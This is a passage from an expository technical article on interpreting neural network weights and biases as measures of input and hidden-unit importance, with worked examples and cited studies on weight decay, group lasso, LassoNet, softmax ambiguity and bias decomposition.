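With η = 0.01 and λ = 0.01, each step shrinks a leftover weight by a ten-thousandth, so 37% of it remains after 10,000 steps and 0.7% after 50,000. With 1,000 training examples in batches of 50, 10,000 steps is 500 passes through the data. After 50 passes, 90% of each leftover weight remains, so using weight decay does not by itself guarantee that the leftover weights have gone.

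Adding inputs that are known to be noise shows what a useless input scores in a particular network. *Variable selection with false discovery rate control in deep neural networks* shuffles values from the real data to make as many noise inputs as there are real ones. It then removes the lowest-scoring inputs, retraining as it goes, until few of the noise inputs remain. In simulations with 64 relevant inputs out of 784, it kept about 62 of the relevant ones and seven irrelevant ones on average. Its score uses the slope of the error, not the weights, but the same noise inputs would give a baseline for sums of weights.

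### Measuring how the weights changed

Ibrahim's "most squares" score tries to remove the leftovers by subtracting the starting weights:

M_i = Σ_j (w_ij(final) − w_ij(start))²

An input scores zero if its weights don't change during training, however large those weights are. On the example network, the scores are 2.36, 74.85 and 6.07, which are 2.8%, 89.9% and 7.3% of the total. These shares are close to those from the plain squared weights because the starting weights were small.

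csiu objects that the result depends on the random starting weights and that the score ignores the output layer. Combining it with weight decay also defeats its purpose. If a useless input starts with a weight of 0.3 and decay shrinks it to 0.003, the score counts almost the whole 0.3 as movement, so the input gets credit for having its weight removed.

de Sá (2019), in *Variance-Based Feature Importance in Neural Networks*, also assumes that the weights of important inputs change more, but tracks them throughout training. The score multiplies the variance of each weight over training by its final absolute value:

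D_i = Σ_j Var(w_ij) · |w_ij(final)|

Multiplying each weight's variance during training by its final size works better with weight decay, because a weight that has shrunk to almost nothing adds almost nothing to the score. But doubling an input's weights throughout training multiplies its score by eight, since the variance quadruples and the final size doubles. The score therefore exaggerates differences between inputs and is even more sensitive than a plain sum to the inputs' units of measurement.

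The published code, *Variance-based Feature Importance in Neural Networks / Deep Learning*, records the weights at the end of each pass through the data, and its variance formula leaves out the starting weights. A weight that goes from 0 to 2 in the first pass and then stays there adds nothing to the score, while one that rises evenly from 0 to 2 over 30 passes adds 0.69. With a large data set, much of the learning may happen in the first pass, and the variance would not include it.

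The code also rescales the scores so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1. The lowest-scoring input therefore always gets 0, even if every input matters.

de Sá reports that the scores correlate highly with those from random forests, which are models that combine many decision trees. This suggests that they pick up something about the data, but it is only indirect evidence about the network, because a random forest may use the inputs differently. The method remains in use through a Python package called *neural-feature-importance*.

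### Penalties that remove an input

Weight decay never quite removes an input, because its pull weakens as the weight shrinks. A penalty of λ · |w| pulls equally hard on large and small weights, so it can bring a useless weight to zero. But it acts on each weight separately, so an input could lose 99 of its 100 weights and still affect the output through the last one. *Binary Stochastic Filtering* (2020) considers the resulting pattern of zeros too unpredictable for selecting inputs.

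The group lasso solves this by penalising the norm of each input's whole list of weights:

λ · Σ_i √(Σ_j w_ij²)

The square root in the norm is essential. *Sparsely Grouped Input Variables for Neural Networks* (2019) notes that squaring the norm would turn the penalty into that of ridge regression, the linear counterpart of weight decay. With the square root, each step reduces the norm by a fixed amount, ηλ. If a useless input has weights 0.3 and 0.4, its norm is 0.5, and with η and λ at 0.01 as before, both weights reach zero together after 5,000 steps. The training procedure has to set them to exactly zero at that point, because ordinary gradient steps would overshoot and leave small values on either side of zero.

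Scardapane, Comminiello and colleagues (2016), in *Group Sparse Regularization for Deep Neural Networks*, applied the group penalty to the outgoing weights of hidden units as well as inputs, so that training could remove either. *Sparse-Input Neural Networks for High-dimensional Nonparametric Regression and Classification* (2017) applies the group penalty only to the first layer and a ridge penalty to the later ones. Without the ridge penalty, training a ReLU network could avoid the group penalty by shrinking the first-layer weights and enlarging later weights to compensate.

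The group lasso also shrinks the weights of useful inputs. Luo and Halabi (2023), in *Sparse-Input Neural Network using Group Concave Regularization*, say that it tends to select unimportant inputs to compensate, and they propose a concave penalty, which grows more slowly as the norm of an input's weights increases. *Consistent Feature Selection for Analytic Deep Neural Networks* (2020) reports that nobody had proved that the plain group lasso selects the right inputs, even with unlimited data. The paper favours a two-step version that fits the network with the ordinary penalty, then refits it with a weaker penalty on inputs whose weights came out large.

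Lemhadri, Ruan and colleagues (2019), in *LassoNet*, took a different route. They added a direct connection from each input to the output, with weight θ_i, and penalised the sum of the |θ_i|. They also required every input-to-hidden weight to satisfy

|w_ij| ≤ M · |θ_i|

where M is a constant chosen by the user. If θ_i reaches zero, all the input's other first-layer weights must be zero too. Setting M to zero leaves only the direct connections, which gives an ordinary linear model with a lasso penalty, while a very large M leaves the hidden layer almost unrestricted.

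In the 2024 comparison by Atashgahi and colleagues, the 100 inputs chosen by LassoNet gave better accuracy than those chosen by weight sums in sparse networks on 11 of the 18 data sets. LassoNet's inputs gave 90% accuracy against 70.5% on lymphoma data, but 86.8% against 96.0% on handwritten digits. So these penalties do not always select better inputs, but they make the result easier to interpret.

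If all of an input's first-layer weights are zero, as is the weight of any direct connection to the output, the output cannot depend on that input, whatever the biases, activation functions and later weights are. Changing the input's unit of measurement does not alter this. A large sum of weight magnitudes is much less conclusive, because the input's effect still depends on everything after the first layer.

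A small but nonzero sum A_i doesn't prove the input is unimportant either. In a network with one hidden layer, the slope of the output with respect to x_i is at most A_i times the largest output weight |v_j| times the steepest slope of the activation function. If A_i is 0.01 but some v_j is 100, the slope in a ReLU network could still be 1. Atashgahi and colleagues had a similar problem with stochastic gates, a method that learns a multiplier between 0 and 1 for each input. Some gates became small but none reached zero, so every input still contributed and the user had to choose a cut-off.

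Even if all of an input's weights are exactly zero in one network, the input may still be related to the outcome. A penalty could remove either of the two thermometers in the earlier example, because the other gives the same reading. Lemhadri and colleagues tested LassoNet on Boston house prices, with 13 real inputs and 13 made of random noise. The version with the lowest test error used 12 of the real inputs and one noise input. This does not show that the omitted real input has no bearing on house prices.

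## Reading hidden-to-output weights as promotion or inhibition

Hidden unit j contributes v_j · s(a_j) to the output, where v_j is its hidden-to-output weight. If its activation s(a_j) rises by 0.1 and nothing else changes, the output changes by 0.1 · v_j. The unit therefore promotes the output if v_j is positive and inhibits it if v_j is negative. Because these weights belong to hidden units, they cannot rank the inputs on their own.

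*Visual Neural Decomposition to Explain Multivariate Data Sets* (2020) applies this reading to a network with one hidden layer, which it uses to explore data. It calls hidden units with a positive outgoing weight positive nodes and those with a negative one negative nodes. The network's output has no bias, so the prediction is high only if at least one positive node is active enough and the negative nodes are mostly inactive.

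This reading is correct but limited, because people usually want to know what happens when an input changes. In Ibrahim's network, h1 inhibits gy, and its outgoing weight of −5.2075 is the largest of the four in absolute size. But all three weights into h1 are also negative, so raising an input lowers h1's activation and reduces the inhibition. This is why x2 promotes gy, and why raising x2 from 0 to 1 added 2.60 to the output in the earlier calculation.

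There are four possible combinations of signs:

| Weight into the unit (w_ij) | Weight out of the unit (v_j) | Activation when x_i rises | Output, through this unit | Units in Ibrahim's network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| + | + | Rises | Rises | h2, h4 |
| + | − | Rises | Falls | None |
| − | + | Falls | Falls | None |
| − | − | Falls | Rises | h1, h3 |

A saturated unit, or a ReLU unit that is switched off, may hardly respond, but its output never moves in the opposite direction. The direction in the fourth column is the sign of the path product w_ij · v_j. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *How and what to learn*, use this sign to call a route from an input to an output a positive or negative pathway. Many units belong in more than one row because their inputs have weights of different signs.

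### When the label is real

For a logistic or tanh unit, the label "promoter" or "inhibitor" depends on how the network is written down, because the sign flip described earlier reverses the label without changing any prediction. For example, flipping h1 turns it from an inhibitor into a promoter and moves it from the last row of the table to the first.

Fortelny and Bock (2020), in *Knowledge-primed neural networks enable biologically interpretable deep learning on single-cell sequencing data*, encountered this problem in networks whose hidden units represent known proteins. They connected the units according to databases of which proteins regulate which, and trained the networks to predict a cell's state from the activity of its genes. The wiring fixes which protein each hidden unit represents, so one can find the same unit in several networks trained separately on the same data.

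Their units are logistic. To measure a unit's importance, they raised and lowered its activation by 0.001 and recorded the change in the predicted probabilities. They regard the sign of this change as largely arbitrary for hidden units, because it differs at random between replicate networks, so they kept only the absolute value. They consider the sign meaningful for input genes, because high activity of a gene can predict a stimulated cell regardless of the signs of the hidden units in between.

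Their explanation is that a negative weight times a negative activation gives a positive number, as two positive numbers do. This fits tanh units better than their logistic units, whose activations are never negative. When a logistic unit is flipped, its activation falls where it used to rise, and the biases of the units it feeds compensate. The conclusion is the same, but absolute values don't show whether a protein's activity goes with the outcome or against it, which a biologist would want to know. A high activation in a unit named after a protein could equally mean that the protein is inactive.

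*Visual Neural Decomposition to Explain Multivariate Data Sets* leaves out the output bias. This makes the labels of logistic units less arbitrary, because flipping a logistic unit requires adding the old v_j to the output bias. Leaving out the bias makes no difference for tanh units, because flipping them doesn't change it.

A ReLU unit cannot be flipped on its own. Its activation is never negative, so a unit with a negative v_j can only subtract from the output. The unit's contribution is convex when v_j is positive, meaning that its slope never decreases as an input rises, and concave when v_j is negative, meaning that its slope never increases.

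*Denoising autoencoder with modulated lateral connections learns invariant representations of natural images* (2014) shows that convex units can compute AND and concave units can compute OR. For example, if x1 and x2 are each 0 or 1, max(0, x1 + x2 − 1) is 1 only when both inputs are 1, so it computes AND. Similarly, 1 − max(0, 1 − x1 − x2) is 1 when at least one input is 1, so it computes OR. Raising an input never lowers the result in either case, even though the AND unit's input and output weights are positive and the OR unit's are negative.

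In the paper's ReLU network, the units that respond most similarly to different versions of a pattern tend to have only negative weights. This makes sense because an OR responds to any one of several alternatives.

A ReLU unit's label as promoting or inhibiting is less well determined if the unit is active in every case in the data, because a unit with the opposite label can replace it. Suppose x lies between −3 and 3, and a unit with pre-activation x + 5 has output weight v = 2. It contributes 2x + 10. A unit with pre-activation 5 − x and v = −2 contributes 2x − 10, so replacing the first unit with the second and adding 20 to the output bias gives the same predictions throughout that range.

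### A score that survives the flip

Rahman, Willmore and colleagues (2019), in *A dynamic network model of temporal receptive fields in primary auditory cortex*, used an excitatory-inhibitory score that combines the sign of v_j with the weights into the unit:

IE_j = sign(v_j) · Σ_i w_ij / Σ_i |w_ij|

The score is 1 if no path product through the unit is negative, and −1 if none is positive. A flip reverses the sign of v_j and of every w_ij, so the score stays the same. For h1 in Ibrahim's network it is

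(−1) · (−9.2109) / 9.2109 = 1

The other three units also score 1. Classifying the four units by v_j alone would give two promoters and two inhibitors, even though raising any input increases the output through all four.

Rahman and colleagues modelled 73 neurons in the auditory cortex of ferrets, each with its own network of 20 logistic hidden units. In one version, each unit had a learned time constant that determined how long its activation outlasted the sound that caused it. When the networks received 25 milliseconds of sound at a time, almost all units with time constants longer than that were inhibitory. The sign of v_j alone could not support this finding, because flipping a unit would reverse that sign.

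The score makes most sense if all the inputs have a natural direction. For sound, an increase in any input means more energy in that frequency band. For other data the direction can be a matter of choice. A data set might record either how dry the soil is or how wet, for example. If x2 in Ibrahim's network had been recorded with the opposite sign, reversing the signs of its weights would give the same predictions, but the four scores would change from 1 to −0.44, 0.24, −0.55 and 0.16.

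A unit with a score near zero can still be strong. For example, incoming weights of 5 and −5 give a score of zero, but the unit may respond strongly to the difference between the two inputs. The score also depends on the inputs' units of measurement, so one should compute it from corrected weights. For ReLU units, the score can be the same even when the units compute different functions, as with the AND and OR units above, which both score 1.

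### Several outputs and softmax

When a network has several outputs, a hidden unit can promote one and inhibit another. In *NNVA*, Hazarika, Li and colleagues (2019) trained a network to predict the concentration of a protein at 400 points around the membrane of a yeast cell. Each of the 500 units in its last hidden layer has 400 outgoing weights, one for each point, and the sign of each weight applies only to that point.

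A classifier is harder to read, because its probabilities have to add up to 1. Softmax computes the probability of class k from the outputs y_k as

p_k = e^(y_k) / Σ_m e^(y_m)

Adding the same constant to all of a unit's outgoing weights multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same factor. This leaves these probabilities unchanged, so the zero point of the weights is arbitrary.

For example, suppose a unit has weights 2, 1 and −1 to classes A, B and C, and the rest of the network gives the three classes equal outputs. When the unit's activation is 0, each class has a probability of 33.3%. When it is 1, the probabilities are as follows:

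| Weights to A, B and C | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, −1 | 70.5% | 25.9% | 3.5% |
| 4, 3, 1 | 70.5% | 25.9% | 3.5% |
| 0, −1, −3 | 70.5% | 25.9% | 3.5% |

Judging by the signs of its weights, the unit promotes two classes in the first row, all three in the second and none in the third. "Promotes class A" can only mean that the unit raises the odds of A against the other classes. Raising the unit's activation from 0 to 1 multiplies the odds of A against B by e, or about 2.7, and the odds of B against C by e², or about 7.4. These factors do not depend on the rest of the network.

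The effect on the probability of B does depend on the rest of the network. Writing h_j for the activation of unit j, the slope of a class's probability is

∂p_k/∂h_j = p_k · (v_jk − Σ_m p_m · v_jm)

As the unit's activation increases, the probability of a class rises if its weight is above the average of the unit's outgoing weights, where each class counts in proportion to its current probability. A has the largest weight, so its probability always rises, and C has the smallest, so its probability always falls. B's weight is in between, and in the example its probability first rises slightly, to 34.6%, and then falls to 25.9%. If the rest of the network gave C an output 3 higher than the others, C would start at 91%, and raising the activation to 1 would increase the probability of B from 4.5% to 15.5%.

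Subtracting the mean of the unit's outgoing weights removes the arbitrary constant and gives 1.33, 0.33 and −1.67 in the example. Weight decay also favours these centred weights, because they have the smallest sum of squares. But B's positive weight of 0.33 still does not guarantee that its probability rises. This problem does not arise with only two classes, because the class with the larger weight always gains probability.

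Flipping a tanh unit also makes its weights ambiguous. The weights 2, 1 and −1 become −2, −1 and 1, so the class the unit promoted most becomes the one it promotes least. An excitatory-inhibitory score for a classifier should therefore compare two classes, using the sign of v_jA − v_jB instead of the sign of v_j. Neither the flip nor the softmax shift changes this score.

### Classes that need two units

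Sometimes no single hidden unit can promote the right class. Feng and colleagues trained a network of 200 tanh units to distinguish three images of the same circle, with brightness 1, 2 or 3 on a background of −1. The network had one output for each image and no biases. As the circle gets brighter, each unit's contribution to an output can only rise or only fall, so no single unit can make the second output largest for the middle image.

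Two units can do it together. Let x be the brightness of the circle and g = −1 the background. Suppose one unit contributes tanh(10x + 15g) to the second output, and another contributes −tanh(10x + 25g). To three decimal places, the contributions are

| Brightness | First unit | Second unit | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

The first unit has an excitatory-inhibitory score of 1 and the second a score of −1. Neither score indicates that the two units together pick out the middle image. In the trained network, Feng and colleagues found roughly equal numbers of these two kinds of unit feeding the second output, and their path products summed to nearly zero.

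### Ranking the hidden units

Ranking hidden units by |v_j| fails for ReLU units, because rescaling can give v_j any size. For logistic and tanh units, flips do not change |v_j|, but a unit with a large outgoing weight may have an activation that hardly varies. For example, a logistic unit with v = 5 and an activation that stays between 0.98 and 0.99 can change the output by at most 0.05, while one with v = 1 and an activation between 0.1 and 0.9 can change it by up to 0.8. The first unit contributes little more than a constant, which the output bias could supply instead.

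Fortelny and Bock's measure has the same weakness, because they changed every activation by the same small amount. In a network with one hidden layer and a linear output, their method would give |v_j|.

It is better to multiply |v_j| by the standard deviation of the unit's activation over the data:

R_j = |v_j| · SD(s(a_j))

R_j is the root-mean-square change in the output when the unit's activation is fixed at its mean. Flipping or rescaling the unit does not change R_j.

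csiu's post contains no data for Ibrahim's network, so computing R_j requires some assumptions. If the units are logistic, the biases are zero and the inputs are independent with standard normal distributions, the results are

| | h1 | h2 | h3 | h4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute outgoing weight | 5.21 | 2.02 | 4.46 | 1.59 |
| Standard deviation of activation | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.43 | 0.30 |
| R_j | 2.29 | 0.68 | 1.90 | 0.48 |

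The order is the same as for |v_j|, but h1 is now 4.7 times as important as h4, up from 3.3 times. Different biases could change the order, because a large enough bias keeps a unit saturated.

*Linear Iterative Feature Embedding* (Sudjianto, Qiu and colleagues, 2021) applies this measure, divided by the standard deviation of the network's output, to a ReLU network that predicts hourly bicycle rentals. Of the 116 hidden units left after pruning, only 13 were more than 2% as important as the top unit. This suggests that a few units account for most of the variation in the output, but the other 103 could still matter together. If each were 1% as important as the top unit and they all rose and fell in step, their combined effect would be about as large as the top unit's. If they were uncorrelated, it would be about a tenth as large.

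Rahman and colleagues used the square of R_j, the variance of the unit's contribution. They called a unit effective if its variance was more than 5% of the total over all 20 units. When the input was 25 milliseconds of sound, they found between two and eight effective units per network. This cut-off is much stricter than the one for the bicycle network, where a unit could pass with 1/2,500 of the largest unit's variance.

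Adding variances this way assumes that the units are uncorrelated, which is rarely true of units that share inputs. If the three images of the circle are equally common, each of the two units in the example contributes a standard deviation of 0.94 to the second output. Their sum also has a standard deviation of 0.94, so each unit appears to account for all the variation.

Redundant units also make rankings unstable. Fortelny and Bock simulated a network in which two hidden units could do the same job. Across replicates, the importance scores of the two units had a correlation of −0.79, so each trained network tended to rely on one or the other. With dropout, which sets randomly chosen units to zero at each training step, the correlation rose to 0.99. On real data from T cells, a dropout rate of 10% raised the median correlation of importance scores between replicate networks from 0.74 to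 0.91, with almost no loss of accuracy.

Another way to test a unit is to set its outgoing weight to zero, as Rahman and colleagues did with their slow units. For a logistic unit, the result depends on the unit's arbitrary sign. Flipping h1 in Ibrahim's network leaves every prediction unchanged but lowers the output bias by 5.21, so removing h1 after the flip gives outputs 5.21 lower than removing it from the original network. Fixing the unit at its mean activation instead gives the same outputs in both networks.

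Sudjianto and colleagues also divided each unit's importance among the inputs by multiplying v_j · SD(s(a_j)) by w_ij. This brings back the rescaling problem, because rescaling a ReLU unit changes w_ij but not R_j. One can therefore compare the values of different inputs within a unit, but comparing values between units requires first fixing the scale of the incoming weights. Their main finding is that the hour and whether it is a working day have the largest values in almost every important unit. Rescaling does not affect this finding, because it only compares inputs within units.

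## What bias terms change in the reading

People who read weights as measures of importance often skip the biases, because a bias multiplies no input. Sarle notes that one can treat a bias as the weight from an extra unit whose value is always one. A constant value cannot account for variation in the output, so the bias can be ignored when judging importance in a linear regression, where the coefficients alone give the effect of each input. In a network with nonlinear activation functions, a hidden unit's bias affects how strongly the unit's inputs act on the output, but scores such as the connection-weight score leave it out.

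### Where on its curve a unit works

Suppose a logistic unit has one input x between 0 and 1, with weight w = 4 and output weight v = 3. If its bias is −2, the pre-activation runs from −2 to 2, across the steepest part of the curve, and the output changes by 2.28. If the bias is 6, the pre-activation runs from 6 to 10, where the curve is almost flat. The weights are the same, but the output changes by only 0.007, about 1/300 as much.

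A ReLU unit with these weights responds differently to the same biases:

| Bias | Pre-activation as x goes from 0 to 1 | Change in output, logistic | Change in output, ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | −5 to −1 | 0.79 | 0 |
| −2 | −2 to 2 | 2.28 | 6 |
| 6 | 6 to 10 | 0.007 | 12 |

With a bias of −5, the ReLU unit outputs zero throughout this range, so its weights have no effect. With a bias of 6, it is always active, and its weights have their full effect. A large positive bias therefore makes the logistic unit barely respond to x but makes the ReLU unit behave like part of a linear regression.

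Bias terms can reverse a ranking of inputs based on path products. Suppose a second input, also between 0 and 1, enters another logistic unit with weight 1, bias −0.5 and output weight 1. Its path product is 1, compared with 12 for the first input. But if the first unit has a bias of 6, the second input changes the output by 0.24, over 30 times as much as the first.

The saturated unit still adds a nearly constant 3, much like an output bias. Sarle advises keeping the output bias anyway, because networks without one are usually harder to train.

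A ReLU unit that is off for every training example stops learning, much as a saturated unit does. In a network with one hidden layer, only weight decay can still change its weights. But the unit may switch on for new data. With w = 4, b = −5 and an output weight of 3, an input of 2 gives a pre-activation of 3, so the unit adds 9 to the output.

Some units are in this state from the start of training. The points where a unit's pre-activation is zero form a boundary, which is a line for two inputs and a plane for three. The weights set the boundary's direction, and its distance from the origin is |b_j| / √(Σ_i w_ij²). Training usually starts with small biases, so the boundaries start close to the origin. In Sarle's example, all the inputs lie between 9 and 10. Very few of the starting boundaries pass through such data, so for most units, every training example falls on the same side. This is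 a good reason to subtract each input's mean before training.

### The output bias as a baseline

In a network with a linear output, the output bias c shifts every prediction by the same amount, like the intercept of a regression, so it doesn't change how any input affects the output.

In a classifier with a logistic output, c sets a baseline in log-odds, where a probability p becomes ln(p / (1 − p)). If the hidden units contribute nothing, the predicted probability is s(c) for every case. The best constant prediction is the share of cases in the class, so training should bring c close to the log-odds of that share. For a disease that 10% of patients have, this is ln(0.1 / 0.9), or −2.20. A strongly negative output bias may therefore mean only that the class is rare. Feindt makes the same point about whole distributions in *A Neural Bayesian Estimator for Conditional Probability Densities*,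 where the right prediction for each case is the overall distribution if the inputs carry no information.

Hidden units seldom contribute nothing, however, and logistic units never do. If one has an output weight of 3 and an average activation of 0.5, it adds 1.5 on average, and c may have to be nearer −3.7 to compensate. A better baseline includes the average contributions:

B = c + Σ_j v_j · mean(s(a_j))

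With a linear output, B is the average prediction. Flipping a logistic unit's sign changes c by v_j but leaves B the same. If training minimises squared error and finds the best value of c, B equals the average target value in the training data.

With softmax, only the differences between output biases matter. Suppose three classes make up 70%, 20% and 10% of the data, and the hidden units contribute nothing. Biases of 1.95, 0.69 and 0 reproduce these shares, but so do −0.36, −1.61 and −2.30. The second class's bias is positive in the first set and negative in the second, so the sign of a bias does not show whether a class is common.

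### A bias depends on where zero is

The value of a hidden bias depends on the point from which one measures the inputs. Measuring x from a new zero point m replaces it with x′ = x − m, and the pre-activation becomes

w · x + b = w · x′ + (b + w · m)

The weight stays the same, but the bias changes from b to b + w · m.

Suppose a unit has weight 0.2 on a temperature in degrees Celsius and a bias of −4, so its pre-activation is zero at 20 °C. Temperatures in kelvins are 273.15 higher, so the bias must become −4 − 0.2 × 273.15 = −58.63 to keep the boundary at the same temperature. The bias is now almost 15 times as large, but the network makes the same predictions. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) uses this kind of shift to construct pairs of networks that differ only in their first-layer biases. The two networks in a pair have the same predictions and the same slopes when their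 inputs differ by a constant.

A hidden unit with a large bias is therefore not necessarily important. The logistic unit above with a bias of 6 had the largest bias in its column and the smallest effect.

Biases can still carry information about a network as a whole. For *Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights* (2020), Unterthiner, Keysers and colleagues trained about 30,000 small image classifiers on each of four data sets. They inspected one of these collections by hand and noticed that networks with a wider range of biases in the first and last layers were often more accurate. Among networks trained with either of two common optimisation methods, a threshold of 0.1 on the largest final-layer bias perfectly separated the accurate networks from those near chance.

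All the biases started at zero, so a wide range of values may only be a sign that training made progress. Unterthiner and colleagues don't claim that the pattern has any particular significance. The pattern also comes from comparing whole networks, so it doesn't rank the units within a network.

### What one can read from centred inputs

Centring the inputs gives the bias a clear meaning. When every input has mean zero, b_j is the unit's average pre-activation over the data. Dividing it by the standard deviation of the pre-activation, σ_j, gives the distance from the average case to the unit's threshold, where the pre-activation is zero. If the pre-activation is roughly normally distributed, the share of cases in which it is positive is

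share ≈ Φ(b_j / σ_j)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. For a ReLU unit, this is how often the unit is active.

For standardised, uncorrelated inputs, σ_j is the norm of the incoming weights, so a ReLU unit with weights 3 and 4 has σ_j = 5. This unit is active for about 16% of inputs if its bias is −5, about 2% if its bias is −10, and about 84% if its bias is 5. Rescaling the unit multiplies b_j and σ_j by the same factor, so these percentages do not change.

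Correlation between the inputs changes σ_j. If the two inputs have a correlation of 0.9, σ_j rises to 6.8, and the unit with a bias of −5 is active in about 23% of cases instead of 16%. If the data are available, it is better to count the cases in which the unit is active.

The ratio is less informative for a logistic unit, because the flatness of its curve depends on the pre-activation itself. Suppose one unit has b_j = 6 and σ_j = 1, and another has b_j = 0.6 and σ_j = 0.1, so the ratio is 6 for both. In about 95% of cases, the first unit's activation lies between 0.98 and 1.00, and the second's between 0.60 and 0.69. The second unit varies more, although its incoming weights are much smaller.

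We cannot tell how often the hidden units in Ibrahim's network are active without knowing their biases. If the inputs are standardised, uncorrelated and roughly normal, the pre-activation of h1 has a standard deviation of 6.9. The pre-activation would be positive in half the cases with a bias of 0, but in only about 2% with a bias of −14.

A unit that is seldom active may still be important. If 2% of patients have a disease, a unit that is active only for those patients could be the most useful one in the network.

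### Negative biases in networks that learn logic

If we know what a unit computes, its bias can help show how. Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025), in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, trained small ReLU networks on logical formulas and looked for patterns in the signs of the weights and biases. Their first network had 16 binary inputs and 16 hidden units with biases, but no output bias. It learned a formula that divides the inputs into eight separate pairs and is true if both inputs in at least one pair are 1.

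The AND unit described earlier, max(0, x1 + x2 − 1), can detect a complete pair because its negative bias prevents one input alone from switching it on. In the training run shown, every hidden unit with a positive output weight also had a clearly negative bias, and the two inputs of a pair had almost identical weights into each of these units. Each unit handled several pairs, and each pair was spread across several units. For example, both inputs of one pair had positive weights into six units.

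Adler and colleagues then tested how far the pattern holds for more complex formulas. They used networks with 32 inputs, an output bias and 16, 32 or 64 hidden units. Each clause contained four inputs, and a formula was true if all four inputs in at least one of its clauses were 1. The number of clauses ranged from 2 to 64, with ten random formulas for each setting.

With few clauses, all or almost all of the units with positive output weights had negative biases. Once there were about 15 to 20 clauses, more of these units had positive biases, whatever the size of the hidden layer. Errors on the training data began to accumulate only when there were about as many clauses as hidden units, so the networks with 32 and 64 units still learned the formulas with few errors after the pattern had begun to weaken. Adler and colleagues conclude that a negative bias is "helpful, but not crucial". They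 suggest that a negative weight from one of a clause's four inputs can replace it.

Units with negative output weights tended to have positive biases when there were few clauses. Adler and colleagues give the example of a unit with weights −1, −1, −1 and 2 from the four inputs of a clause and a bias of 1. If the fourth input is 1, the unit switches off only when the other three are also 1. Otherwise it is active and lowers the output because the clause is incomplete. If only the fourth input is 0, the unit is also off, so another unit has to detect that case.

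The signs of these biases depend on coding the inputs as 0 and 1. If the values are −1 and 1 instead, the unit that detects a complete pair becomes max(0, z1/2 + z2/2), where z1 and z2 are the recoded inputs. This unit has no bias, but it still switches on only when both inputs are present. The finding that holds under both codings is therefore about the threshold, and someone looking for negative biases in a network with differently coded inputs could miss it.

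### Splitting an output into an input part and a bias part

For a ReLU network, one can calculate exactly how much of a prediction comes from the inputs and how much from the biases. In a network with one hidden layer, a unit that is on contributes v_j · (b_j + Σ_i w_ij · x_i), and a unit that is off contributes nothing. Collecting the terms gives

y = Σ_i (Σ_(j on) v_j · w_ij) · x_i + (c + Σ_(j on) v_j · b_j)

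where "j on" means that the sum includes only the units that are on for this case. The first part multiplies each input by the current slope of the output with respect to it. The second part contains the output bias and the biases of the active units, each multiplied by its output weight.

Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, prove that the output of a ReLU network of any depth can be split into a part from the inputs and a part from the biases. Without biases, multiplying all the inputs by a positive number multiplies the output by the same number, so the output equals the sum of each input times its slope. The same argument covers biases if each one is treated as a weight on an extra input fixed at one. *Generating Attribution Maps with Disentangled Masked Backpropagation* (2021) writes out the result for three hidden layers, with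 one term for the inputs and one for each layer's biases. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) applies the split to each class of a classifier separately.

The split can also start from a hidden layer. *Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations* (2020) divides an image classifier's score of 23.7 for "gazelle" into a contribution from the activations in layer 6 and contributions from the biases in layers 7 to 16.

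Bias terms account for predictions that the slopes cannot explain. Srinivas and Fleuret consider the formula y = 1 − max(0, 1 − x). At x = 2, the hidden unit is off, so the slope and the input part are both zero, and the output of 1 comes entirely from the output bias. At x = 0.5, the unit is on and the two biases cancel, so the input part equals the whole output of 0.5. Changing the output bias would change every prediction without changing any slope.

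Within a region where the same units stay on, the network is a linear formula with one slope per input and a constant. A list with one score per input has too few numbers to record both, so the biases need numbers of their own.

How a unit's contribution divides between its input and its bias depends on the zero point of the input. A ReLU unit with input weight w = 4, bias b = −2 and output weight v = 3 contributes 3.6 at x = 0.8, with 9.6 from the input and −6 from the bias. Measuring x from 0.5 makes the input 0.3 and the bias 0, so the whole 3.6 comes from the input. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* describes DeepLift, a method that explains the difference between a prediction and the prediction for a reference input. The biases cancel in that difference, but the user has to choose the reference.

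Even with a fixed zero point, the split does not determine how much each bias contributes. The earlier formulas max(0, x) − max(0, x − 1) and 1 + max(0, −x) − max(0, 1 − x) are equal for every x. At x = 2 the bias part is 1 in both, but it comes from a hidden bias in the first and from the output bias in the second. Treating a bias's contribution as the importance of its unit would therefore assign different importances for the same function.

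For logistic and tanh units, Srinivas and Fleuret replace the curve with its tangent at the current pre-activation and count the remainder as an implicit bias. The saturated logistic unit with a bias of 6 contributes 2.99 at x = 0. Of this, 0.04 comes from the explicit bias and 2.95 from the implicit one. Batch normalisation also produces implicit biases, and they found that these were often much larger than the explicit ones. Someone who reads only the stored bias parameters of such a network would miss most of the bias part.

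Srinivas and Fleuret used the split to map the important pixels in an image, adding maps of the biases' contributions to the map for the inputs. On ImageNet photographs, blacking out the pixels their maps ranked lowest changed the output less than blacking out those ranked lowest by the other methods they tested. On a second set of images, removing the pixels their maps ranked highest and retraining reduced accuracy more than it did with the other methods. These results suggest that the bias terms help locate important regions, but some of the improvement may come from combining information from many layers.

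The maps do not split the output exactly. They use absolute values and rescale each layer's map before adding it. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) notes that they also omit the biases of fully connected layers. In a network with only fully connected layers, like the small examples here, no bias would appear in the map.

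## Combining both layers into one score per input

Most scores that use both layers start from the path products, w_ij · v_j, but differ in how they add these products up. At least three different calculations are in use under Garson's name.

### The connection-weight score

The connection-weight score is the plain sum of an input's path products, with their signs:

C_i = Σ_j w_ij · v_j

For x1 in Ibrahim's network, the route through h1 gives (−0.8604) · (−5.2075) = 4.48. The full set of path products is

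| | h1 | h2 | h3 | h4 | Score | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 4.48 | 2.15 | 0.62 | 1.69 | 8.94 | 9.8% |
| x2 | 34.46 | 3.05 | 23.67 | 2.12 | 63.30 | 69.0% |
| x3 | 9.03 | 2.84 | 6.34 | 1.24 | 19.46 | 21.2% |

csiu calculated the shares by dividing each score by the total of the three. This is safe only when all the scores have the same sign. Scores of 3 and −2 would become 300% and −200%. Dividing by the total of the absolute scores gives 60% and −40%, which is easier to interpret.

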